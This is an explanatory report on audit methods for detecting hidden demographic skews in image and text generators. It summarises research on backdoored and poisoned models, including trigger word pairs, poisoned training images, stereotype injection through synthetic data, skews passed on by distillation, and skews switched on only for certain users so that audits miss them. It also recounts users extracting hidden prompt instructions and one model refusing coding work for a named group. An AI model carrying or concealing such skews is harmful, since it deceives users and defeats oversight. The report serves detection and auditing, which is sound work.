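# Audit-study methods for detecting hidden demographic skews in image and text generators

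## What an audit study is and how it applies to a generator

An audit study is a field experiment for detecting discrimination. A researcher sends out requests that match in every respect but one, such as the race that an applicant's name suggests, and compares the responses. Social scientists use the method mainly where surveys are unreliable, because people asked about their own prejudice tend to give the socially acceptable reply, as Gaddis notes in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (2017). In older audits, matched pairs of trained actors went to job interviews, but no two actors match perfectly, and the actors know what the researcher is looking for. A correspondence audit avoids both problems by using matched written applications instead of actors.

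Researchers now run such audits on generators, models that produce images or text from a written prompt. A generator can treat people unequally, such as when a company uses it to screen job applicants. It can also depict them unequally, for instance by drawing nearly every scientist as a man. Some of these patterns are obvious after a few dozen outputs, but others appear only when the prompt contains a particular word or combination of words, and a general fairness test usually misses them.

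### The 2004 résumé experiment

In the best-known correspondence audit, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés. They started with real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and swapped in schools and employers from the other city. They then sorted the résumés into a higher-quality and a lower-quality pool. Most ads received four résumés, two from each pool. Of the two résumés from each pool, they randomly chose one to carry a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and gave the other a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington.

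The names came from Massachusetts birth records. Employers may not associate a name with a race even if it is statistically distinctive, so the researchers also asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are common among African-Americans but which many respondents did not identify as African-American.

The study counted a callback when an employer left a voicemail or sent an e-mail inviting the applicant to an interview. Of the 2,435 résumés with White names, 9.65% drew a callback, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. At these rates, applicants with White names needed about 10 applications per callback, and those with African-American names needed about 15. The study estimated that a White name increased callbacks by as much as eight more years of work experience would.

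Survey data provide less direct evidence of discrimination than an audit does. Before audits became common, economists compared the wages or employment of Black and White workers with similar measured skills and attributed the remaining gap to discrimination. Neumark (2012) explains the obvious objection in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. The measured skills may not capture everything that affects productivity, because employers see things about applicants that the data don't record.

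Random assignment removes that objection. Each résumé has two possible outcomes, one under each name, and the researcher observes only one of them. If chance alone decides which name a résumé gets, the two groups of résumés will be alike on average in everything else, including features nobody recorded. In the 2004 data, the White-named and Black-named applicants averaged 7.86 and 7.83 years of experience, and 72% of each group had a college degree. Because the name is the only systematic difference between the groups, it must account for the gap in callbacks, apart from sampling error.

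The experiment identifies the effect of a name, which is narrower than the effect of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that some employers may not notice the name and that many African-Americans do not have a distinctive one. The experiment also measures callbacks, not job offers. One of the more technical objections, which Neumark takes up, is that a group's greater variability can be mistaken for discrimination even when the group averages match.

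The design works at large scale. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the average describes many of them poorly, and this problem is worse with generators.

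### Two audits that a generator allows

An auditor can include a person's demographic details in the prompt and examine how the generator's output portrays that person, or omit those details and record which demographic groups appear in the output.

Putting the demographic detail in the prompt repeats the résumé experiment with a model as the employer. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of candidate profiles for real job postings, identical except for the name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen for each candidate. Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, said yes to White-named candidates more often by 2.12 percentage points. Only the White-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named one did in 443. In the remaining 94%, both got the same answer. None of the 13 later models significantly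 favoured White names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. The same method works for any decision that a model can make about a person. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) applied it to hiring, lending and medical triage.

Applications can be matched more closely when auditing a language model than when auditing an employer. A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice, so an audit of employers has to send different résumés and rely on randomisation to balance the differences between them. A language model that handles each request separately has no memory of the previous one, so Gao and colleagues could submit the identical profile under both names and compare the results. They also set the models to give their most probable answer every time, which removes most of the random variation between runs.

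Another kind of audit leaves demographic details out of the prompt and counts how often each group appears in the output. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. Women make up 46% of American doctors, but three of the four models produced mostly women when asked for doctors. Image models can skew the other way. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* (2026) examined 4,400 pictures of anaesthesia, pain and intensive-care staff from four image generators and found 68.5% men on average, and up to 90% in leadership roles. The prompts and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but it would be unwise to assume that a finding about "doctors" in one medium holds in the other.

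These two kinds of audit support different conclusions. An audit that varies the name and records the decision has a built-in comparison, because each application is paired with one that differs only in the name. An audit that uses a neutral prompt has no such pair, so a count of men and women is evidence of a skew only if the auditor says what it should be compared with. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of the open image model Stable Diffusion, and 76.4% of the people were men. That figure is far from an even split, but half of the occupations are historically male, so some excess of men would be expected from a model that matched the workforce. The result for "scientist" is harder to explain this way, because women hold 48% of such jobs in US labour statistics but appeared in only 1% to 18% of the images, depending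 on the version.

An auditor can still run an experiment with neutral prompts by changing one phrase and comparing the results. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested four phrases that most speakers would treat as interchangeable, generating 400 images per phrase from each of two commercial models. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew a man 99.2% of the time for "a human being" and 27.5% of the time for "someone". Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the wording caused the difference. That conclusion doesn't depend on what the right share of men is.

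### Skew, trigger, implanted, learned

A demographic skew is a systematic shift in who is depicted, or in how people are treated, by gender, race, age, religion or a similar trait. A generator's output varies randomly, so if eight of ten pictures of a nurse show women, that may be due to chance rather than a systematic shift.

A trigger is a word, topic or combination in a prompt that makes a skew appear. In Balestri's data, the word "someone" acts as a trigger because it reverses the model's usual preference for men. Triggers can be everyday words, which is partly why they are hard to find.

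Some skews depend on a combination of words. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) altered copies of Stable Diffusion so that particular word pairs would change a feature of the picture that the prompt leaves open. In one copy, the pair "doctor" and "reading" was meant to produce dark skin. With both words in the prompt, 80.8% of the altered model's images showed a dark-skinned doctor, compared with 18.2% for the unaltered model. With only one of the two words, the average was 32.6%, compared with 13.2%. Such a pair is a composite trigger, which works fully only when its elements appear together, though here one word alone had some effect. A user who asked for a doctor reading a book would have no reason to complain, because the image would match the prompt.

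The skew in that altered model was implanted, meaning someone put it into the model or its training data on purpose. A learned skew arises from ordinary data, training or model compression without anyone intending it. The outputs alone may not reveal which kind a model has. Naseh and colleagues measured both kinds as the share of images that contain the feature in question, and some of their unaltered models scored high. One of their alterations was meant to make Chinese people who are eating look old. The unaltered model already did so in 43.9% of images, compared with 12.2% for unrelated prompts, and the alteration raised the figure to 68.8%. An auditor who saw only the 43.9% could easily have suspected, wrongly, that someone had tampered with the model.

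### Why an average misses a triggered skew

Most fairness benchmarks run a model through a broad set of prompts and report an overall rate. This design is very poorly suited to detecting a skew that depends on a trigger.

Suppose a generator depicts women in 50% of its images, and someone has altered it so that a certain word in the prompt raises the share to 100%. If the word occurs in one prompt in a thousand, the share of women over all prompts rises by 50 points × 0.001 = 0.05 points, from 50% to 50.05%. An auditor comparing overall rates would need about 15.7 million images each from this model and an unaltered one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

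The required sample is so large because it grows with the inverse square of the difference. For the same 50-point shift, a word ten times rarer needs a sample a hundred times larger, as the following figures show.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Change in the overall rate | Outputs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | about 157,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | about 15.7 million |
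| 0.01% | 0.005 points | about 1.57 billion |

A weaker skew raises the number needed, just as a rarer word does. If the trigger moved the share of women by 5 points instead of 50, the number needed in the third row would also be 1.57 billion.

No existing audit comes near these sizes. The 1.5 million profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected, a very large audit by current standards, are less than a tenth of what one group would need in the third row. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias in language models, contains 15,678 ambiguous questions by the count in *BiasFreeBench* (2025), about a thousandth of what one group would need. In a random sample of that many prompts, about 16 would contain the trigger, and it would change about 8 outputs, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 63. A benchmark is also a fixed list rather than a random sample, so if the trigger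 word is not on the list, repeating the prompts any number of times will not reveal the skew.

For example, on prompts with neither trigger word, the altered "doctor" model produced the target feature in 7.7% of images, compared with 7.3% for the unaltered model. That difference is within the noise for samples of 6,000 images, the size Naseh and colleagues used, so an auditor who tested only such prompts would have had no reason to suspect the model. On prompts with both trigger words, the gap was more than 60 percentage points.

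Pooling can also hide large, common skews when they run in opposite directions and cancel out. Across Balestri's two models and four phrases, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced 93.7% women and GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men, but the pooled figure was a seemingly mild 61.5% women. Within the GPT figure, the word "someone" also shifted the result in the opposite direction from the other three phrases.

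An auditor who knows which word to test needs far fewer images. In the example with the 50-point shift, twelve images from each model, all with the trigger in the prompt, give an 80% chance of detecting the shift under a standard exact test. In the blind comparison, nearly all of the 15.7 million images come from prompts where the two models behave identically.

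## How demographic skews get into models and how large they are

The number of outputs an audit needs depends on the size of the skew, so an auditor should know what sizes are realistic before writing prompts. In published experiments, skews that researchers implanted on purpose usually moved the outcome by tens of percentage points. Skews that nobody is known to have implanted vary more, from about 8 points in a case involving insecure code to more than 70 in Balestri's image audit.

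The implanted skews described here all come from laboratory demonstrations. Researchers rarely publish attacks that failed, so the figures probably overstate what a typical attempt would achieve.

### Implanted skews in image models

Naseh and colleagues needed only 400 poisoned images to make a copy of Stable Diffusion react to a pair of ordinary words. Poisoned images are training images that carry the unwanted feature. Of the six cases they report, three changed a person's apparent age, gender or skin colour, and the rest changed details such as a hat or the colour of a wall.

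How often the feature appeared depended on the test prompts. With one short prompt per case, repeated 1,000 times, an average of about 94% of the images contained it. With 300 longer and more varied prompts per case, which are closer to what users type, 47% to 81% did. The unaltered models sometimes produced the feature too, and subtracting their rate leaves a shift of 25 to 63 percentage points. In the gender case, on prompts that contained both "professor" and "cinematic", 68.5% of the altered model's images showed a female professor, compared with 8.6% of the unaltered model's.

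An auditor should plan for the lower figures. Naseh and colleagues note that users are more likely to notice a feature that appears in almost every image, so a real attacker might aim even lower.

These models would have passed a common quality check, the CLIP score, which measures how closely an image matches its prompt. On prompts with both trigger words, the altered and unaltered models scored around 20, and no altered model differed from its unaltered counterpart by more than 0.1. The score can't detect the skew because the prompt doesn't specify the skewed feature.

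When Naseh and colleagues mixed the 400 poisoned images into a training set of 200,000, the feature still appeared far more often than in an unaltered model. Further training on up to 50,000 clean images weakened the effect but did not remove it. A company that adapts an open model for its own products could therefore inherit a skew that someone else put there.

In all six cases, a viewer can point to the feature in the picture. In *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) implanted a skew with no fixed visual mark by changing the pictures' emotional tone. In one example, a girl's crossed arms relax and she begins to smile. In other images, the tone might come from the background or a group's behavior.

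To measure the effect, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, compared pictures side by side. It rated the altered model's pictures more negative in 80.2% of cases, compared with 14.4% when both pictures came from the unaltered model. For a version altered to make pictures more positive, the figures were 83.7% and 6.7%. The score for how well pictures matched their prompts again hardly changed, from 0.3633 for the unaltered model to 0.3637 for the negative version and 0.3602 for the positive one.

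Counting men and women would not detect this skew. The experiment changed the tone of all pictures of people, which is not a demographic skew, but the same change would be one if it affected pictures of only one group. The example images also include gender, cultural and religious versions, which the researchers did not measure in the same way.

This skew needs no trigger word either, because it applies to every prompt. Huang and colleagues point out that a provider could switch it on only for certain users, identified for instance by their internet address. They did not test this, but auditors outside the targeted group would then get normal pictures whatever prompts they used.

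### Implanted skews in language models

Language models can pick up a stereotype about a group from text that never mentions that group. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a model an instruction that stated a stereotype as fact, such as that men are better leaders, and had it write stories and computer code. They discarded every text that referred to the group, even indirectly, and trained other models on the rest.

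They measured the result with BBQ, the bias test mentioned earlier. Its ambiguous questions describe a situation and then ask something the text doesn't answer, such as who probably planted a bomb, so the correct answer is always "unknown". The score combines how often a model gives some other answer with how strongly those answers follow the stereotype. A score of 0 means the answers lean neither toward nor against the stereotype, and 100 means the model gives the stereotyped answer every time.

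Averaged over four stereotypes, about Muslims, poor people, Black people and men, the scores rose as follows.

| Model | After training on stories | After training on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +25.2 | +15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +19.5 | +2.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +16.4 | +5.5 |

Training on solutions to maths problems had almost no effect; the largest rise was 2.5 points. Cho and colleagues suggest that a maths solution leaves much less room than a story for incidental content.

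The figures in the table somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because they generally use each model's highest score during training. For Llama and the stereotype about Muslims, the peak was 46.3 points, but the rise after three passes through the data was 31.7. That shift is still large and very specific, since the average score for other religions fell by 3 points over the same three passes. A test that averaged over all religions would therefore have shown very little.

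The skew also appeared when the models wrote freely. Before training, a judge model rated 18.8% of Llama's answers about poor people as biased, and training raised that by 61.6 percentage points. The rise was 49.6 points for race and 26.4 for religion. Attempts to implant the opposite of a stereotype, such as that poor people are diligent, moved the figures by less than 5 points. Skews therefore seem easier to implant when they agree with something the model has already learned.

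The attack lowered scores by 3 to 8 points, instead of raising them, when a model with its normal safety training wrote the texts. The effect also weakened or vanished when the model that wrote the texts and the model trained on them came from different families. Texts from a Mistral model raised another Mistral model's score by 19.3 points, but texts from a Llama model raised it by only 6.6. Training on Llama's texts slightly lowered OLMo's score.

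Cho and colleagues report that general abilities barely changed, with losses of at most 0.12 percentage points on tests of science questions, maths and programming. The units may be wrong. The programming test, MBPP, has fewer than 1,000 problems, so one answer should move the score by more than 0.1 points, yet the reported changes include 0.03 and 0.05. If the figures are really fractions, the largest loss is 12 points, and an ordinary benchmark would show that the model had changed but not how.

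The trigger in these models is, in effect, a question about the targeted group. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) compared topic triggers like this with triggers that require a particular word. They altered an older open model, Llama-2-7b-chat, to give slanted answers about Joe Biden, abortion or OpenAI. Some versions gave slanted answers to any question on the topic, while others did so only if the question also contained a chosen word such as "honestly" or "balance".

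A separate model rated how negative the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1, and the unaltered model scored 0.13. Topic triggers raised the average to between 0.21 and 0.48, depending on the training method, while word triggers raised it to between 0.17 and 0.22. Much of that difference may come from the training answers rather than the trigger, because the most effective topic method used answers from GPT-4, a stronger model. The other topic methods averaged 0.21 to 0.29, not much above the word triggers.

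The outcome here is opinion about a politician, a policy and a company, so the sizes don't carry over directly to demographic skews, but the distinction between topic triggers and word triggers does. A topic trigger works across many wordings, so an auditor who asks about the topic at all has a good chance of setting it off, while a word trigger is set off only if the auditor happens to use the word.

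Attempts to make the model more positive barely worked. The best score was 0.10, and the unaltered model already scored 0.13, which left little room to improve. The same limit applies to any skew that pushes a model further towards its default. If a generator already draws women 94% of the time, a trigger can raise that share by only 6 percentage points, and an auditor would need a much larger sample to detect that increase than to detect a shift the other way.

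As with the image models, a general benchmark would have given little warning. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, mostly stayed within 5 percentage points of the original 46%.

A skew can also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) implanted advertising for a fictitious company in a teacher by poisoning 25 of its 10,000 training examples. They intended the adverts to appear only in summaries of product reviews. The adverts appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's summaries and 76.9% of the student's, and never in other tasks.

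The researchers describe the 7.5-point increase from teacher to student as amplification, but results varied by 7 to 10 points between runs, so the increase could easily be chance. A second experiment, with 50 poisoned examples spread over many tasks, gives much better evidence. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the adverts appeared in 5.6% of the teacher's answers and 33.4% of the student's.

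Chaudhari and colleagues got similar results with five other kinds of implanted behaviour, including phishing links and insecure code, but none was demographic. Their second experiment is still a good reason to audit a distilled model directly. On unfamiliar tasks, the student showed the skew in one answer out of three, but an auditor who tested only the teacher would have found it in about one in 18.

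### Skews that training produced by accident

Most skews probably arise without an attacker, because the training data are already lopsided. Many image models have been trained on LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) examined 79,902 faces from it. One face classifier labelled 57% to 61% of them as male, and another labelled more than 70% as male. Both labelled 50% to 60% as White.

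According to both classifiers' labels, the data also over-represent women among younger people and happy faces, and men among older people and angry faces. A model that learned these associations could draw more men whenever a prompt contained a trigger word such as "senior" or "furious", without anyone intending it.

Filtering the training data can introduce a skew too. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, models trained on data filtered to remove graphic and explicit images sometimes produced more images of men and fewer of women than models trained on the original data, although the filter's purpose had no obvious connection to gender. OpenAI found the shift by comparing the two sets of models, and corrected for it.

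Balestri's audit shows how large the skews in current commercial models can be. Besides the gender differences described earlier, a classifier labelled 96.4% of the 3,200 people as White. It labelled no one as Black in 1,600 images from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, and 38 people as Black in the images from GPT Image 1.5. The people also looked young, with an average apparent age of 26.5 in Gemini's images and 31.7 in GPT's.

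The racial skew was much the same for all four neutral phrases. The gender skew reversed in only one model, GPT, when the prompt used the word "someone". The share of women in Gemini's images stayed between 86.5% and 99.5% for all four phrases. A word that reverses the result in one company's model may have little effect in another's, so auditors can't simply reuse a list of known trigger words.

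Balestri could observe only the outputs, which don't show where a default came from. Gemini's strong skew toward women contrasts with the male majority in LAION-5B and may reflect different training data, later tuning or something else.

The best-documented triggered skew in a language model is in the quality of its work for different groups. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese developer, 50 programming tasks and varied only a phrase describing whom the code was for, such as "run by Uyghurs" or "based in Taiwan". It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the phrase, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

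When the prompt contained no such phrase, 19% of the code had serious security flaws. That rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is a relative increase of 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. The tasks were identical, so the phrase should have made no difference.

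The Tibet figure on its own is weaker evidence than it seems. Each version of the phrase produced 250 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, the gap is only just significant on a simple test. Among 120 comparisons with the baseline, about six would pass that test by chance, and CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single number because the worst results involved groups and places that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, which CrowdStrike had reason to suspect in advance.

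The effect on refusals was much larger. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. An auditor who scored only the finished code would have missed these refusals.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate these groups with bad things in general. CrowdStrike says this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the model learned the skew as a side effect of a policy about something else.

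### Adjustments that developers made on purpose

Developers sometimes deliberately shift the demographics of the images their models generate, usually to counteract a learned skew. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique to make images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In internal tests, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique as without it. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so the shift could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

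OpenAI announced the change but not how it worked. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes how users soon found out by giving DALL·E 2 unfinished sentences. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". The obvious explanation was that the system had added the word to the end of his prompt. A spokesperson confirmed to the magazine that the system added a race and gender to such prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

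Google had more trouble with a similar aim, and in February 2024 it paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app about three weeks after launch. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that users were complaining about images that misrepresented the race of historical figures. Google explained the next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong.

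Raghavan did not say what the tuning consisted of. According to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, about two weeks before the pause the AI specialist Peter Gostev published a prompt that exposed the app's hidden instructions. He saw that when Google modified a user's prompt, it added mentions of different ethnicities. Google has given no figures for how much this changed the images.

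DALL·E 2 applied a demographic adjustment only when the prompt left out race or gender, so an auditor who specified both in every prompt would never have seen it. To find the adjustment, an audit has to include prompts that leave those details out.

Which product the auditor tests also matters. OpenAI applied its technique "at the system level", and Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google's underlying models. A researcher who reaches a model through a programming interface may therefore see different demographics from someone who uses the app. CrowdStrike avoided this problem by running its own copy of DeepSeek-R1 instead of using DeepSeek's app or interface, so it could be sure that the flaws and refusals came from the model.

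Outside the laboratory, users found these skews by noticing strange pictures or exposing hidden instructions, and researchers found them by testing words they had chosen in advance. Nobody found them with a general fairness benchmark.

| Case | Trigger | Size of the shift | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | Two ordinary words together | 25 to 63 points more images with the feature | Researchers implanted it |
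| Huang and colleagues | None; applies to every prompt | Negative tone up 66 points, or positive tone up 77 | Researchers implanted it |
| Cho and colleagues | A question about the targeted group | Up 16 to 25 points on BBQ after training on stories, 3 to 16 after code | Researchers implanted it |
| Das and colleagues | A topic, or a topic plus a chosen word | Negativity up from 0.13 to 0.21–0.48 (topic) or 0.17–0.22 (word) | Researchers implanted it |
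| Chaudhari and colleagues | A type of task | Adverts up from 0% to 69% in the teacher and 77% in the student | Researchers implanted it |
| Balestri | The choice of neutral phrase | Women from 0.8% to 72.5% (GPT), 86.5% to 99.5% (Gemini) | An audit with four neutral phrases |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A named group or region | Insecure code up from 19% to 27.2%; 45% refusals for Falun Gong | An audit with 121 versions of a phrase |
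| DALL·E 2 | No race or gender in the prompt | Users 12 times as likely to see diversity; no shares published | OpenAI announced it; users exposed the method |
| Gemini app | A request for a picture of people | No figures published | A user exposed the instructions; others complained about the pictures |

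## Defining the comparison

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model draws more women when the prompt asks for a cinematic picture. To test this, the auditor chooses an outcome, such as the share of images that show a woman, and a set of base prompts that leave gender open. The model then generates images from each prompt with and without the word "cinematic". The trigger effect is the change in the outcome rate:

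*trigger effect = rate with the trigger − rate without it*

The share of images with a given feature depends on which images are included in the total. Naseh and colleagues divided the number of images with the target feature by the number of all images. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues generated 3.2 million images from 3,217 gender-neutral prompts and counted women as a share of the images showing either women or men. They left out images with no identifiable man or woman, images showing both, and prompts with too few usable images, which removed 29% of the total. If a word makes a model draw landscapes instead of people, the share of women among all images falls, but their share among images of women or men can stay the same.

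### Subtracting the effect in a reference model

Ordinary words have demographic associations, so a trigger effect does not by itself suggest tampering. When Girrbach and colleagues asked five image models for a person and an everyday object, about 77% of the images for jewellery prompts showed women, compared with about 21% for metal objects. An auditor who tested the word "ring" could therefore find a large effect in a model that nobody had tampered with.

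The auditor therefore measures the same change in a reference model and subtracts it:

*excess effect = trigger effect in the audited model − trigger effect in the reference model*

Economists call this quantity a difference-in-differences. Using it greatly changes the result for the model that Naseh and colleagues altered to make Chinese people who are eating look old. That model showed old-looking people in 14.1% of images when the prompt contained neither trigger word and in 68.8% when it contained both, an increase of 54.7 percentage points. In the unaltered model, the rate rose from 12.2% to 43.9%, or 31.7 points. The excess effect is therefore 23 points, less than half the effect measured in the altered model alone.

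The subtraction assumes that, without the alteration, the trigger would have had the same effect in the audited model as in the reference. This is reasonable when the audited model is a copy of the reference with some extra training, but much less so when two companies built the models separately.

### Choosing the reference

For a fine-tuned model, the closest reference is usually its base model. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) built an audit method on this comparison in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*. They measured how much closer a language model's internal representations of sentences about a group lay to positive sentences, such as "This person is trustworthy", than to negative ones, then subtracted the same measure for the base model. Because fine-tuning rearranges these representations, they described each sentence in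 both models by its similarity to the same 1,000 anchor sentences.

The resulting shift correlated with the change in biased output in 15 of the 18 settings tested. In some cases, though, the base model was already biased against a group, and fine-tuning on harmless data reduced the bias. A fine-tuned model can therefore be less biased than its base and still be biased, and a shift of zero may mean that both are equally biased. Jeliński and colleagues also stress that a difference in how two models represent a group is not evidence of discrimination on its own.

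Ordinary fine-tuning can change a model's biases, so a difference from the base model doesn't show that anyone implanted a skew. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured bias towards politicians, countries and companies. The average size of the bias was 0.346 in models tuned to follow instructions and 0.432 in base models. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect was very small. The paper gives the same two figures for the variation between languages, so one pair may be a copying error.

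A fine-tuned model also has to be compared with the same model before fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) compared two large models fine-tuned to match candidates to jobs with a smaller base model, because the researchers had not tested the large one before fine-tuning. They acknowledge that the differences combine the effects of fine-tuning and size. They did compare one fine-tuned version of the small model with its own base model, and the bias score fell by 0.012, with a confidence interval that included zero.

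An earlier version of the same product is often the only reference available for a commercial model. It can show when a skew appeared if the auditor saved outputs from the old version or can still use it. But developers change many things between versions, so the comparison can't show which change caused the skew. Gupta and Brown's figures for scientists, for example, varied widely between versions of Stable Diffusion without any sign of tampering.

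Using an earlier version or a base model as the reference can hide an inherited skew. In the distillation experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues, the teacher and student both put adverts in most of their summaries, so an auditor who used the teacher as the reference would have missed most of the problem.

A rival company's model is less likely to share an implanted skew, but it has associations of its own, so subtracting its effect from the audited model's can mislead. In Balestri's data, changing "a human being" to "someone" lowered the share of men by 71.7 percentage points in GPT Image 1.5 and by 13 points in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. Subtracting Gemini's change from GPT's gives GPT an excess drop of 58.7 points. Reversing the subtraction gives Gemini an excess rise of 58.7 points, although its share of men fell. The subtraction alone can't establish which model is unusual. Gemini also drew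 men in only 13.5% of its images for "a human being", so its share couldn't have fallen much further.

Several rival models make a better reference than one, because auditors can see when an effect appears in only one of them. Girrbach and colleagues found that the five models they tested produced broadly similar gender ratios. But those models came from only two families, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five unrelated models would be.

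A comparison with population statistics instead tests whether the people in the images resemble the people in some real group. About 40% of US dentists are women, but in images from three of the five models that Girrbach and colleagues tested, women made up at least 70% of the dentists. Such comparisons are possible mainly for occupations. Women appeared in only about 3% of images for prompts about mowing the lawn, and the researchers had no comparable statistics for that activity. They suspect that the models exaggerate real differences in everyday activities as well, but say they can show this numerically only for jobs.

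Official statistics are even less useful for measuring a trigger effect, because an auditor needs one figure for the prompt with the trigger and another for the prompt without it. Statistical offices publish the share of professors who are women, but not the share of women among professors in cinematic photographs.

None of these references defines what is fair. A model that matches the workforce reproduces whatever discrimination shaped it, and a model that draws equal numbers of men and women misrepresents the current makeup of many occupations. *Lost in Translation* (2026) makes a similar point about audits that compare a model's stereotype scores in other languages with its score in English. These audits measure consistency with English, so a model that is equally prejudiced in every language gets a perfect result. Whether an excess effect is harmful is therefore a separate judgment.

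### Four cells for a composite trigger

To test a pair of words, an auditor needs prompts with neither word, with each word alone and with both. These four conditions let the auditor separate the effect of the pair from the effect of each word.

In their gender case, Naseh and colleagues meant the pair "professor" and "cinematic" to produce female professors. In one of their political cases, they meant "president" and "writing" to produce a bald president in a red tie. The target in this second case isn't demographic.

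| Words in the prompt | Altered model | Unaltered model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.0% | 6.4% | 0.6 points |
| "professor" only | 59.7% | 14.7% | 45.0 points |
| "cinematic" only | 37.9% | 15.8% | 22.1 points |
| "professor" and "cinematic" | 68.5% | 8.6% | 59.9 points |
| | | | |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| "president" only | 18.6% | 8.5% | 10.1 points |
| "writing" only | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.7 points |
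| "president" and "writing" | 64.6% | 12.0% | 52.6 points |

One simple measure subtracts the average for a single word from the figure for the pair, then compares the results for the altered and unaltered versions of a model. For the professor model, the single-word averages are 48.8% in the altered version and 15.25% in the unaltered one. The pair is 19.7 points above the average in the altered version and 6.7 points below it in the unaltered one, a difference of about 26 points. For the president model, where the averages are 9.8% and 4.4%, the same calculation gives about 47 points.

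On this measure, both pairs look like composite triggers. But the measure is positive whenever two words each have an effect. If two words each added 20 points and neither influenced the other, the pair would add 40, which is 20 more than their average.

The interaction avoids this problem. It is the effect of one word when the other is present, minus its effect when the other is absent, which comes to:

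*interaction = both − first word only − second word only + neither*

Applying the formula to the differences in the last column gives about 42 points for "president" and "writing". As expected of a composite trigger, "writing" adds 42.5 points to the difference between the models when "president" is in the prompt and only 0.7 when it isn't.

"Cinematic" adds 14.9 points when "professor" is present and 21.5 when it is absent, an interaction of about −7 points. The words therefore have slightly less effect together than their separate effects would predict. Naseh and colleagues used 300 prompts per cell, and an interaction this small could easily come from the choice of prompts. The altered model has a very large gender skew, but these figures are not evidence that the skew depends on combining the two words.

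The skew also appears in prompts that contain only one of the trigger words. "Professor" alone accounts for 45 of the 60 points, so an auditor who tested "professor" without thinking of "cinematic" would still find a large skew. Naseh and colleagues list this leakage as a limitation of their attack. They could reduce it in other cases by training on more normal images whose captions contained only one trigger word, so a more careful attacker could leave less for an audit to find.

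By the same calculation, the interaction ranges from about 10 to 35 points in their other four cases. It is positive in all six cases except the gender case.

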